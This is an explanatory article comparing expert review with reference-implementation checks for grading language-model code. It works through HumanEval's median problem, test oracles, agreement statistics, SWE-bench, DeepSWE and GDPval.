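# Grading language-model answers to programming questions: expert review and comparison with reference implementations

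## What is being graded, and the two ways of grading it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write program code on request, and anyone who plans to rely on that code needs a way to tell whether it is right. Researchers need one to compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and developers need one to decide whether to use a model's suggestion. There are two basic ways to grade an answer. In expert review, a person skilled in the language, the subject or the particular codebase reads the answer and judges it. In the other method, a program compares the answer with a reference implementation, a solution that the grader already takes as correct.

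*Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) sorts programming tasks by input and output: description to code, code to description, and code to code. Writing a function or a database query from an English request is description to code, explaining existing code is code to description, and fixing a bug is code to code. How an answer can be graded depends on what kind it is. A program can compare the values that functions return, or the rows that two queries return from the same database. A code change has to be applied to its project before anyone can run it. An explanation can't be run, so a grader must either read it or compare its wording with a reference text.

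Whatever the kind, the standard is the specification: what the question, with its stated context, requires of an answer.

### One question, graded twice

HumanEval, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2021, contains 164 handwritten Python problems and can be downloaded from Hugging Face. Each problem has a docstring (a short description inside the function), a solution and several tests. Problem 47 is to write a function that returns the median of a list, which is the middle element once the list is sorted, or the mean of the two middle elements if the list's length is even.

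Suppose a model replies with a function that returns None, Python's value for "nothing", if the list is empty. Otherwise, the function sorts a copy of the list and returns the middle element or the mean of the middle two.

In the comparison, a program calls the model's function on five lists and checks each result against a stored value, which is also the value that HumanEval's own solution returns. For the list 6, 5 the stored value is 5.5, and for 8, 1, 3, 9, 9, 2, 7 it is 7. The model's function matches on all five lists, so it passes. It would have failed with one mismatch. The comparison checks only the results, so a function that returned the same values without sorting the lists would also pass.

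A reviewer reads the question, then the code. They check that the code sorts the list before picking values, treats odd and even lengths separately, and picks the right positions, perhaps by working through a short list on paper. They also see the opening line, which returns None for an empty list, and consider whether that is the right result. The five tests never reached this case because none of their lists is empty.

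The docstring does not say what to return for an empty list. HumanEval's reference solution crashes on one because zero is an even number, so the code takes its even-length branch and tries to read an element that does not exist. This looks like an accident of how the code was written, since neither the question nor the tests mention the case. Precedents conflict. The median function in Python's *statistics* module raises an error on empty data, while an exercise on the teaching site Invent with Python specifies None, although its text mistakenly names the mode function instead of the median. Mathematics does not settle the question either. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) includes a proof that the median is unique "for any list", but the formula behind the proof uses elements that a list of length zero does not have. Other HumanEval problems do address empty lists. In the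 Hugging Face copy, problem 12 specifies None for an empty list, and problem 69 states that the list is not empty.

For the empty list, the specification permits several behaviours, the reference crashes, and the reviewer has an opinion about what the code should do. The result of the comparison depends on how the people who built the tests handle this input. If they leave it out, the model's answer passes. If they generate expected results by running the reference on a large batch of inputs that includes the empty list, they must either drop that input as outside the question or record the crash as the required behaviour. If they record the crash, the model's answer fails because it returns None.

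That last outcome is a false rejection, a right answer graded as wrong, and the opposite error is a false acceptance. The median problem could also produce a false acceptance. The longest of its five test lists has seven elements, so a function whose sorting routine failed only on longer lists would pass.

The same problem also contains a mistake. One of the two examples in the docstring gives the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20 as 15.0, which is the mean of 10 and 20. The middle two numbers in order are 6 and 10, so the median is 8.0, and the test for that list checks for 8.0. A model that computes the median correctly therefore passes, while one that fits its code to the example fails, though it could fairly be defended on the grounds that the example was part of the question. *Safurai 001* (2023), a report on an early coding model, reproduces an answer in which the model explains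 the median correctly, then adds a usage line with the same six numbers and a comment giving the result as 15.0. Comparing returned values would not catch this error, because it ignores comments, but a reader who worked out the median could.

### Patches, hidden tests and rubrics

In many benchmarks, the task is to change an existing software project. The reference implementation is then the gold patch, the human-written change that the project's maintainers (the people who decide which changes go in) merged. Two good fixes for the same bug may have few lines in common, so graders seldom compare the text of a model's change with the gold patch. Instead, they decide whether the change passes by running hidden tests, which the model does not see. If the model could see them, it could write code that passed the tests without solving the problem.

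Some evaluations still compare an answer's text with a reference. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that the two share. Renaming the variables in a correct median function lowers its score, even though the function behaves the same. Exact match is stricter and suits tasks with one short result, such as predicting what a program will print. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that 38.2% decide correctness by passing tests and 28.7% by exact match.

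Reviewers often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric for an explanation of the median might require that the text mention sorting, cover lists of even length, and include a correct worked example. Such a rubric can look much like a specification. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, distinguishes the two by purpose. It classes a lasting description of what the program should do as a specification, whoever wrote it. If a person supplies criteria for one round of judging, the review treats the criteria as that person's own and the verdict as resting on that person.

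### The oracle problem

Running the median function on a list takes no effort, but working out what it should return takes some, and for many programs it takes a great deal. Software testers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. The standard survey is *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015). A person can serve as the oracle for a list of six numbers, but some programs exist because nobody knows the result beforehand, and these have no list of correct outputs to check against.

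Barr and colleagues formally define an oracle D as a function that takes a record of what a tester did to a program and how the program responded, and returns true or false. The function is partial, meaning that it returns nothing for some records. For example, five stored values give no verdict on the empty list. They compare D with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that covers every case and is always right, and that nobody has except for trivial programs. D is sound if it makes no false acceptances, so that G accepts everything D accepts, written D(a) ⇒ G(a). It is complete if it makes no false rejections, so that D accepts everything G accepts, written G(a) ⇒ D(a). They observe that, in general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

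These definitions apply to one record at a time, but a grader wants a verdict on the whole answer. All five median tests may be sound, and the function that fails on long lists may still pass because nobody ran it on a long list.

Testers use "false negative" for a failure that the oracle reports as a pass (*A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing*, 2026). Someone scoring a model's answers would naturally call the same event a "false positive", because for them a pass is the positive result. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

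Both grading methods are meant to substitute for G. Comparison with a reference descends from what testers call a pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program that a separate team writes independently, perhaps in another language. If the two versions return different outputs for the same input, one of them is wrong, and someone has to find out which. Differential testing is the search for such inputs. Grading against a reference adds the assumption that when the outputs differ, the model's answer is wrong.

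Expert review corresponds to what the survey calls the human oracle, a last resort when no automated oracle is adequate. A person brings unwritten knowledge, such as informal expectations, the norms of a field, and a sense of what the asker wanted. Barr and colleagues allow that, philosophically, a human oracle could be both sound and complete if correctness is simply a matter of human judgement. But that view leaves no way to describe disagreement between two competent people. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) treats such disagreement as ordinary. Software engineering is partly a social process, so one engineer's oracle may differ from another's, and it is unreasonable to assume that a system has a single true oracle.

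Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defending a verdict, which the form of a check does not reveal. A test that requires None for an empty list looks the same whether its author took the requirement from the question, copied it from a run of the reference or thought it sensible. They would limit trust in a verdict according to the kind of source behind it, though they grant that a defective specification can deserve less trust than a well-checked reference. Their argument for this ordering is conceptual, and they offer no error rates. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes all oracles as heuristics that are useful for making decisions but sometimes wrong.

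### Measuring agreement between reviewers

If reviewers can differ, it helps to know by how much. Suppose two of them each judge the same 100 answers:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| A rejects | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 70 answers, a raw agreement of 0.70. Some of that would have happened anyway. Each reviewer accepts 65% of the answers, so if both handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both accept 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225 of the time and both reject 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225 of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.545. Kappa measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the reviewers actually covered:

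kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.34

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles more than two reviewers and missing verdicts, has the same two reference points.

The correction matters most when nearly all answers are good or nearly all are bad. Two reviewers who each accept 95% of answers at random will agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa will be zero. Kappa also depends on how the disagreements are split between the reviewers. If A had accepted and B had rejected all 30 disputed answers, raw agreement would still be 0.70, but chance agreement would drop to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.40, even though one reviewer would now be stricter than the other. High values are easier to reach on narrow questions. Cao and colleagues report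 0.76 to 0.92 for annotators who only had to note whether a paper mentioned certain practices. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, since two reviewers who both trusted the 15.0 in the docstring would agree perfectly.

### Who settles a disagreement

*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) calls for testing methods to specify which source of authority settles a disagreement. There are three main views on which source to use when grading model answers. Some people favor the reference implementation because they consider a working solution, applied in the same way to every answer, a firmer standard than any individual's reading of the question. Others favor expert review, arguing that only someone who understands the question can tell what it requires, especially when the reference is wrong or stricter than the question. A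 third group would have experts write and audit the checks and a machine apply them.

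## The case for checking against a reference implementation

People who would let the reference implementation settle disagreements first point to the time expert review takes. DeepSWE, a benchmark that Datacurve released in May 2026, has 113 large coding tasks, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page covers 36,289 graded responses to them. The average reference solution is 668 lines of code, according to Datacurve. A reviewer who spent only fifteen minutes on each response would need about 9,000 hours, or more than four working years. A program graded the responses instead. People still had to write the tasks and the checks, but they only have to do that once, no matter how many responses are graded.

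A well-built automated check also gives the same result each time it is run on the same answer in the same environment, whoever runs it. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, a framework for benchmarking code generation, count repeatability among the properties a benchmark must have, and they describe human ratings of code as subjective and laborious. Repeatable checks also make it easier to see how much a model varies. Epoch AI, a research group, reports DeepSWE scores from four runs of the whole task set for each model configuration. If the grader is consistent, differences between those runs come from the answers.

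The other argument for this method is fairness. The program that runs the check has no information about who wrote the code, so a famous laboratory's model gets no benefit of the doubt, and confident comments and elegant names don't affect the result. A clumsy function that returns the right values passes. Anyone who doubts the verdict can read the check, rerun it and object to a particular line. DeepSWE came out on 26 May 2026, and by 31 May an outsider had published an audit of it online. *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) runs each task's checks on that task's reference solution to see whether the solution passes.

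How much of this a grader actually gets depends on what the program compares.

### Comparing the text

The crudest comparison never runs the code. BLEU dates from 2002, and Paul and colleagues give its formula:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, wₙ is the weight given to sequences of that length, and BP is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference.

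Scoring an answer by its word overlap with a reference can rank wrong code above correct code. Suppose a function should add two numbers and the reference line is `return a + b`. The score is the geometric mean of two shares: the answer's words that occur in the reference, and its adjacent word pairs that do, counting operators as words. The wrong answer `return a - b` shares three of its four words and one of its three pairs with the reference, so it scores √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.5. The correct answer `return b + a` shares all its words but none of its pairs, so it scores 0.

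Researchers found the same weakness on real tasks. According to *ScenEval* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024), Kulal and colleagues found in 2019 that BLEU did not reflect whether code worked, and Hendrycks and colleagues later found that it was inversely correlated with working code. Kulal's group proposed running the code instead and calling it correct if it passed every test case.

Later measures were designed to improve on text comparison. CodeBLEU, from 2020, also compares syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program nest, and the way data flows between variables. That makes it less sensitive to surface wording, but a program with one wrong operator still has almost the same tree as the right one. Similarity scores now have a smaller role, as a supplement to unit tests. A pass or fail result doesn't show how close a failed answer came, so Nogueira and colleagues report similarity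 to a valid solution beside the unit-test results.

### Comparing what the programs do

Programmers compared the behaviour of two programs long before language models could write code. In 1981 Davis and Weyuker noted that programmers ordinarily run a program on some test cases and consider it correct if those run correctly. This assumes that someone can recognise a correct run. They described a pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program written independently, which lets testers compare results when nobody can tell whether a run is correct.

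Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. The paper includes programs written to find an unknown answer, programs that produce more output than anyone could check, and programs whose tester has misunderstood what they should do. The drawback of the pseudo-oracle was that somebody had to pay for a second program. In grading language models, however, the trusted version already exists, and each new answer is another version to run against it.

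By 1985 a programmer at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre was making this comparison part of everyday work. *An Effective Test Strategy* describes using a random-number generator to construct sequences of operations, then comparing the program's behaviour with that of a simulation. The tester could replay any sequence exactly to narrow down which step caused a failure. The report concedes that the method lacks the theoretical completeness of formal verification, but gives the programmer's impression, not backed by measurement, that the resulting programs were about as free of bugs as verified ones would have been.

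McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, applied the idea at industrial scale to C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. Compilers suit this approach because it is tedious to work out by hand what a long random program should print. McKeeman gave the same program to several compilers and looked for one whose result differed from the others. In McKeeman's words, the trade is "to use many computer cycles instead of human effort".

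Writing the test inputs took most of the skill. Random characters seldom got past a compiler's first stage, so McKeeman's team built test programs at seven levels of quality, from strings of characters, through grammatically correct C, up to programs modelled on a template. Tests at the low levels still exposed bugs. One compiler could not handle a number with too many leading zeros, and another rejected the expression `1==1==1`. Gulzar, Zhu and Han's *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* describes how engineers at Google have used the same technique to compare two versions of one program.

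Checking a single function against a reference can take very little set-up. The programming newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a fast multiplication routine. The programmer can draw two random numbers, multiply them with the new routine and with ordinary multiplication, which serves as the reference, and check that the results are equal. The computer can repeat the check thousands of times with new numbers.

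### What a clean run establishes

Random inputs allow a grader to put a figure on a pass. Suppose the grader draws n inputs, independently of one another and of the answer, and the answer matches the reference on all of them. Let p be the mismatch rate, the probability that the two programs differ on a fresh input from the same source. The probability of n matches in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A value of p that makes this less than 5% is hard to reconcile with the clean run, so the upper limit for p at 95% confidence is the solution of

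(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 matches, the 95% upper bound on the mismatch rate is therefore about 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million matching inputs, which a laptop can test in a few minutes for a function like the median.

The mismatch rate applies only to the generator that produced the inputs. If the generator makes lists of up to 20 elements and the answer missorts only lists longer than 50, the mismatch rate is zero, and testing three million inputs finds no more errors than testing ten. The rate also depends on the reference, because the outputs still match when both programs make the same mistake.

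The 95% applies to each answer separately, so grading many answers requires more care. Among 100 wrong answers that each differ from the reference on 0.3% of inputs, about five would match it on all 1,000 inputs tested.

Hand-picked tests, such as the five lists HumanEval uses to check a median function, come with no such figure because they are not drawn at random. A good tester chooses inputs that are likely to break a program, so a handful may well be more useful than thousands of random ones, but nobody can express that judgement as a percentage.

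### What a mismatch establishes

A single mismatch proves that the two programs differ, but not that the answer is wrong. McKeeman claimed only that a bug "may have been exposed", because two outputs can differ and both be correct. For example, the C standard leaves the behavior of some constructs up to the compiler, so two good compilers can handle them differently.

McKeeman's system dealt with this by filtering. When the compilers disagreed, it rebuilt the test program with added checks for violations of the C standard and discarded the case if it found one. It printed only a few significant digits of a decimal number, so that rounding did not count as a difference. It also dropped any test that crashed one of the comparison compilers, since the purpose was not to find bugs in those compilers.

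That last rule would remove the empty list from the test inputs for the median problem. Defenders of reference checking think routine decisions like this can settle most disputed mismatches. Someone decides which inputs the question covers and how closely the outputs must agree, and the program then applies those decisions to every answer.

### Tests written for the reference

A change to a large project can't be checked by running a single function on random numbers, so graders use tests that programmers wrote for the project. The best-known example is *SWE-bench*, for which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed changes, from 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. For each one, they ran the new tests on the old code, then applied the rest of the change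 and ran them again. They kept only the pull requests for which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

This procedure sorts the tests into two sets. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, while pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presented 500 tasks screened by human reviewers, explains that graders take success on the fail-to-pass tests to mean that a change solves the issue, and continued success on the pass-to-pass tests to mean that it has not broken unrelated parts of the project.

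One of the tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that calling the function `kernS` on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" stopped with an error, because the code read a variable before giving it a value. Grading a model's answer then goes as follows:

1. The model receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, but none of the tests.
2. It returns a patch, and the grader applies the patch to the code. If it does not apply, the answer fails.
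3. The grader runs the fail-to-pass test, which calls `kernS` on the reported text and requires the expression 2*x/(x-1) in return.
4. The grader runs the pass-to-pass tests. One failure in either set and the answer fails.

The model can repair the function differently from the maintainers. It could give the variable a value earlier or avoid the line that reads it, and either fix would pass the tests. That freedom matters more for larger changes, and the average gold patch in SWE-bench changes 33 lines across three functions.

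A pass establishes less than OpenAI's description suggests. In the SymPy case, it shows that the reported example now works and that the selected older tests still pass. A patch that hard-coded the expected expression for that one piece of text would also pass. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of tasks have at least two fail-to-pass tests, so the other 60% have only one. More tests check existing behaviour, with a median of 51 per task. But, as Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the benchmark runs only the tests in files that the original fix also touched, and other researchers have found passing patches that break tests elsewhere in the project.

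SWE-bench also shows that repeatable grading can take a lot of work. OpenAI found that the software environment was sometimes so hard to set up that tests failed regardless of what the model had written. It worked with the benchmark's creators on a new grading program that runs each task in a container, a packaged copy of the system and libraries the task needs. Some difficulty remains. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists 484 of the 500 tasks as validated on Epoch's own machines.

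### Missing behaviour and extra behaviour

Tests taken from a reference are better at finding what an answer lacks than what it adds. For example, a tool that generates inputs to exercise each branch of a reference median function will produce a list of odd length and one of even length. An answer that omits the even case, which testers call an omission error, will fail on the second list.

Now suppose that an answer handles both cases correctly but also returns 0 whenever the list contains 4242. Nothing in the reference would lead the tool to try 4242, and random inputs would seldom include it. This is a commission error, meaning behaviour beyond what the reference defines. Paul and colleagues' example is malicious code. SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests catch such an error only if the extra behaviour breaks something that an old test covers.

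ScenEval, their benchmark of 12,864 Java tasks, therefore runs the comparison in both directions. The test generator EvoSuite produces one set of tests from the reference solution and another from the model's answer. The system first deletes any test that fails on the program it came from. It then runs both sets on both programs and accepts the answer only if both programs pass every test. A test generated from the model's answer to cover the branch for 4242 would have 0 as its expected output, but the reference would return the true median, and the mismatch would expose the added branch.

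In 2024 tests, ChatGPT passed 75.64% of the textbook tasks and 67.07% of those from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. These scores combine the two sets of tests, so they don't show how often the second set changed the result. Adding the second set catches more wrong answers but also rejects more correct ones. For the median function that returns None on an empty list, the second set would include a test that the reference fails, so the grader would reject a permitted answer.

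### Proving that two programs are equivalent

A proof that two programs always return the same output would rule out both kinds of error and would not depend on any choice of inputs. Suppose the reference adds the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and the answer returns n(n + 1)/2. For n = 0 both give 0. From n to n + 1 the loop adds n + 1, and the formula grows by

(n + 1)(n + 2)/2 − n(n + 1)/2 = n + 1

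so the two agree for every n from 0 upwards.

The proof assumes that integers can be any size, which is true in Python. In a language that uses signed 32-bit integers, the product n(n + 1) overflows at n = 46,341, while the loop's total still fits. Random tests with n up to 10,000 would miss this, but someone attempting the proof with 32-bit arithmetic would find it.

No procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent for every pair of programs. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003), which is about finding inputs that separate two related programs, notes that the general problem is undecidable, so any analysis must be unsound or incomplete. For any program P, a program that returns 0 immediately is equivalent to one that runs P and then returns 0 exactly when P eventually stops. An algorithm that decided equivalence could therefore decide whether P stops, and Alan Turing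 proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every P. Some pairs can still be proved equivalent, and such a proof is the strongest result a comparison can give, but it shows only that the answer matches the reference, including any mistakes in the reference.

### Writing better tests

Without a proof of correctness, some wrong answers will pass. McKeeman wrote that "Testing is always incomplete", and defenders of reference checking agree, but they argue that tests can be improved and that the improvements last. When somebody finds a wrong answer that passed, they can add the input that exposes it and test every later answer on that input too. McKeeman also suggested turning each reported bug into a template that generates many similar cases. HumanEval+, an extended version of the HumanEval benchmark, increased the average number of tests per problem from 7.7 to 774.8.

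Adding tests does not always improve grading. Brand and Denain warn that adding tests that only the gold patch can pass makes a task harder or even impossible, because the model isn't shown what it has to match. The tests need to check the question's requirements more strictly while allowing more variation in everything else.

Datacurve built the 2026 benchmark DeepSWE after an audit of an older one, SWE-Bench Pro, found that it had accepted some incorrect solutions and rejected some correct ones. DeepSWE's tasks cover 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, the tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never submitted to the projects, which makes it less likely that a model has seen them in training. Each task has a handwritten checking program. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE* documentation, these programs test the behaviour described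 in the prompt and accept any solution whose observable behaviour is correct, whatever its internal names and structure.

SWE-bench's tests come from developers who wrote them to accompany their own bug fixes and had no reason to consider other solutions. If the task were to add a command that exports a report, such a test might call the developer's internal function by name, and every solution that named it differently would fail. A check in DeepSWE's style would instead run the command and read the exported file.

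The grading procedure also keeps stray files and altered settings from carrying over into the tests. The model works in an isolated container and commits its changes when it finishes. A script then extracts those changes as a patch and applies them in a fresh container, where the hidden tests run. The grader saves the score and the messages from any failed tests, so a sceptic can look up why an answer failed.

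Datacurve never uses the reference solution in grading, but includes it for reviewers to spot-check. This removes the risk that an accident in the reference becomes a requirement, but it makes the checking program the standard. That program depends on its author's interpretation of what the prompt asks for and which behaviour counts as observable. An audit like Kim's can establish that the reference solution and the checks agree with each other, but a person has to read the prompt to judge whether both agree with it.

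## The case for expert review

People who prefer expert review argue that a good answer to a programming question meets the asker's need in the place where they will use it, and that the question often describes this need incompletely. For example, a hospital analyst might ask for a function that returns the median waiting time without mentioning that the lists have gaps where a clerk forgot to enter a time, or that a colleague will have to maintain the report that calls the function. A reference implementation written from the question would just compute a median. A reviewer who knows the analyst's work would notice if an answer counted each gap as a wait of zero minutes, which would lower the median.

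A reviewer can object to problems that nobody listed beforehand. Defenders of reference checking can reply that the analyst should have mentioned the gaps, and that a test could then cover them. That is fair, but only for problems somebody anticipates.

Many of those objections concern code whose output is correct. Suppose a function looks up customers by name, and builds its database query by pasting the name into the query text. It returns the same rows as the reference for every ordinary name, but a visitor who types query language instead of a name can make the database run it. A tester who thinks of this attack can add an input for it, while a reviewer can see the flaw in the code whatever the tests contain. Similarly, a change that fixes a one-line bug and also rewrites the module around it may pass every hidden test, but the maintainers then have to read and support several hundred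 lines they never wanted. If the code is also hard to follow, the next person to change it will work more slowly and make more mistakes.

A reviewer can find errors in the question as well as the answer. The HumanEval median problem has a wrong worked example in its docstring, and the most useful answer would compute the median correctly and point out the error. Comparing returned values gives no credit for pointing it out.

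### Three projects under review

Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, compared the two kinds of grading on the same programs. They had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 each build a Python project from scratch three times, using a fixed series of 14 prompts. The project, taken from a university assignment, scores how similar each pair of species is from raw DNA, builds a family tree from the scores, and sorts the species into clusters. The researchers also required the code to be production-ready, meaning clean, documented and with settings that a user could easily change.

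One of the researchers wrote a reference implementation by hand. Seven tests then checked the files that each program produced, and four of these tests compared the files with the reference's results. SonarQube, a tool that scans code for known bad patterns, gave all nine programs its top grade for security, reliability and maintainability. Ten volunteer developers also reviewed one program from each model. They rated 14 statements about each program, such as whether it would be easy to test, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They could add comments, and then they chose the program they would rather work on.

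| Program by | Tests passed (of 7) | Developers who chose it (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6 |

The six-to-four split between Claude and DeepSeek means little, since ten coin tosses come out at least that uneven about 75% of the time. It is more interesting that no developer chose the GPT-4.1 program, which passed twice as many tests as Claude's. If all ten developers had picked at random, the chance of at least one program getting no votes would have been about 5%.

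The developers' comments help to explain the result. Developers complained that the GPT-4.1 program had a chaotic structure, poor code comments and little documentation, and that it hard-coded values that users should have been able to change. Hard-coding those values breaks a requirement of the assignment, but none of the seven tests covered it, and SonarQube's top grade for maintainability did not reflect it.

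This is a small study, and Szych and Schwerk call its survey results exploratory. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn and describe no attempt to hide which model wrote which program. They say they picked each model's program mainly by tests passed, but their results show that Claude's third attempt passed three tests, one more than the attempt they sent out for review. Preferring to work on the Claude program is also different from judging it correct. It failed five of the seven tests, so a developer who took it on would have to repair it.

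### Review protocols

The developers gave scores, comments and a preference, and each of these supports a different conclusion.

In everyday software work, a maintainer reviews a change and either accepts it or requests changes. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has had maintainers judge model-written changes in this way, and FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, uses the same standard. Acceptance shows that a responsible person would use the answer as it stands. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* applies a similar test. A researcher there tried to hand over several real tasks to AI, including rebuilding the web interface of an economic model, and counted a task as completed only if the result was good enough to want to use. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects from the data company Scale AI, the grader decides whether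 a "reasonable client" would accept the work, and so has to imagine the client's judgment instead of relying on their own needs, as the Epoch researcher could. In both cases, a yes or no doesn't show how close a rejected answer came to being accepted.

Scores for separate criteria give more detail. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, had two people score 450 model answers from 1 to 5. For summaries of code, the criteria were readability, from 1 (very confusing) to 5 (extremely clear and concise), and consistency with the code. Each evaluator also gave an overall score, which did not have to be the average of the other two. This is sensible, because a clear summary of something the code does not do might score 5 for readability and 1 for consistency, and the average of 3 would make a useless answer look passable. Scores show where an answer is weak, but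 they are hard to compare across people, because a strict reviewer's 3 may be a lenient reviewer's 4.

Pairwise preference avoids that difficulty, since strict and lenient reviewers can both say which of two answers is better. The verdict gives only an order, though, and the better of two answers may still be wrong. Scale AI converts such preferences into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess, and fixes the rating of the human baseline at 1,000. In the standard form of the system, the share of comparisons that A should win against B is

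E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A model rated 800 should therefore beat the human's work about 24% of the time.

Including a professional's work in every pair gives the ranking a fixed point. The professional's work serves as a competitor rather than a reference implementation, so a model's answer can look nothing like it, or do something it does not do, and still win. The significance of a win depends on how good the professional was.

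### GDPval

The largest example of this protocol is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, so its figures describe professional work in general and not only code. Professionals built the tasks from their own past work. They needed at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and had to pass a video interview and a background check, complete training, and pass a quiz. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished work that a professional produced for it. The average task would take an expert about seven hours.

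For a public subset of 220 tasks, graders from the same occupation received the request, its files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work. They ranked the work and explained their rankings. A single comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of nine comparisons per task and model. The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, which is now more than a year old, produced work that graders judged at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

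Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. A model that OpenAI trained to imitate the experts' grading agreed with them 66% of the time. These figures are less impressive after correcting for chance. If every verdict were a simple choice between two pieces of work, each equally likely to win, chance agreement would be 50% and the figures would correspond to kappas of 0.42 and 0.32.

The 71% is some evidence that the experts are unreliable, though part of the disagreement probably comes from close calls. Graders weighed style, format and relevance as well as correctness, so two competent people can disagree about whether a plain, accurate report is better than a well-presented one with a small error. The 66% is weaker evidence that a machine does nearly as well. If human graders differ because each has their own biases, some of the differences cancel out over nine comparisons, but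 an automated grader would apply any bias it has to every answer, and more comparisons would not help. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders, and do not consider the automated one a full substitute.

The graders' written reasons were also useful because, unlike the message from a failed test, they could cover problems no one had thought to check for. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. The researchers then wrote a prompt that made GPT-5 convert its files to images and check their layout. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors dropped from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

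GDPval is a weaker test of whether work meets the asker's need than it might seem. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its tasks are well-defined and relatively self-contained. The graders judged how well each piece of work fitted a complete written request, whereas in an ordinary job, part of the work is finding out what the request should be.

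### The conditions of a review

A reviewer's verdict on an answer may depend on conditions such as whether they know who wrote it. A reviewer who expects a certain model to be careless will look harder for carelessness, and one who admires it may skim. Removing the model's name only partly solves this. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. The researchers left these signs in because editing them out would have changed the work under review.

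The strength of an expert's verdict also depends on how long the review took. A reviewer who spent fifteen minutes on a 668-line answer, the average length of a reference solution in DeepSWE, would have about 1.3 seconds per line. That is enough to get an impression of the structure but not to trace what the code does when a list is empty. Accepting an answer after such a quick review is much weaker evidence than a verdict from GDPval, where a comparison took over an hour.

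A reviewer who can run the code can settle their own doubts. Seven of the nine programs in Szych and Schwerk's study did not run as delivered, for reasons such as a syntax error or a variable name that changed between files. A reviewer can easily miss such faults when reading, but running the program reveals them within seconds. Reviewers still need to read the code, since the insecure customer search runs without problems. But a reviewer who only reads has to work out in their head what the program would do, and a mistake there can make their verdict wrong.

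Maintainers can also judge code using knowledge of the project that an outsider lacks. They may know that a neatly written new function does the same job as an existing one, or that the team plans to delete the whole module next month. Wang and colleagues ran into a related problem. In their first attempt at one task, they gave the models only the names of the project functions to call, and the resulting code was so hard to interpret that human scores would have meant little. They switched to tasks with at most five such functions and added a short description of each. They also limited the study to programming languages that their evaluators knew.

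The size of these effects is unclear. Neither Patwardhan and colleagues nor Szych and Schwerk had people review the same answers under different conditions, so their results cannot separate the effect of blinding or extra time from that of other factors. A report of an expert verdict should at least state the review conditions, just as a test report states which version of the software ran.

### Grading against an employer's own standard

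Epoch AI has graded models by the standard it applies to its own employees. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

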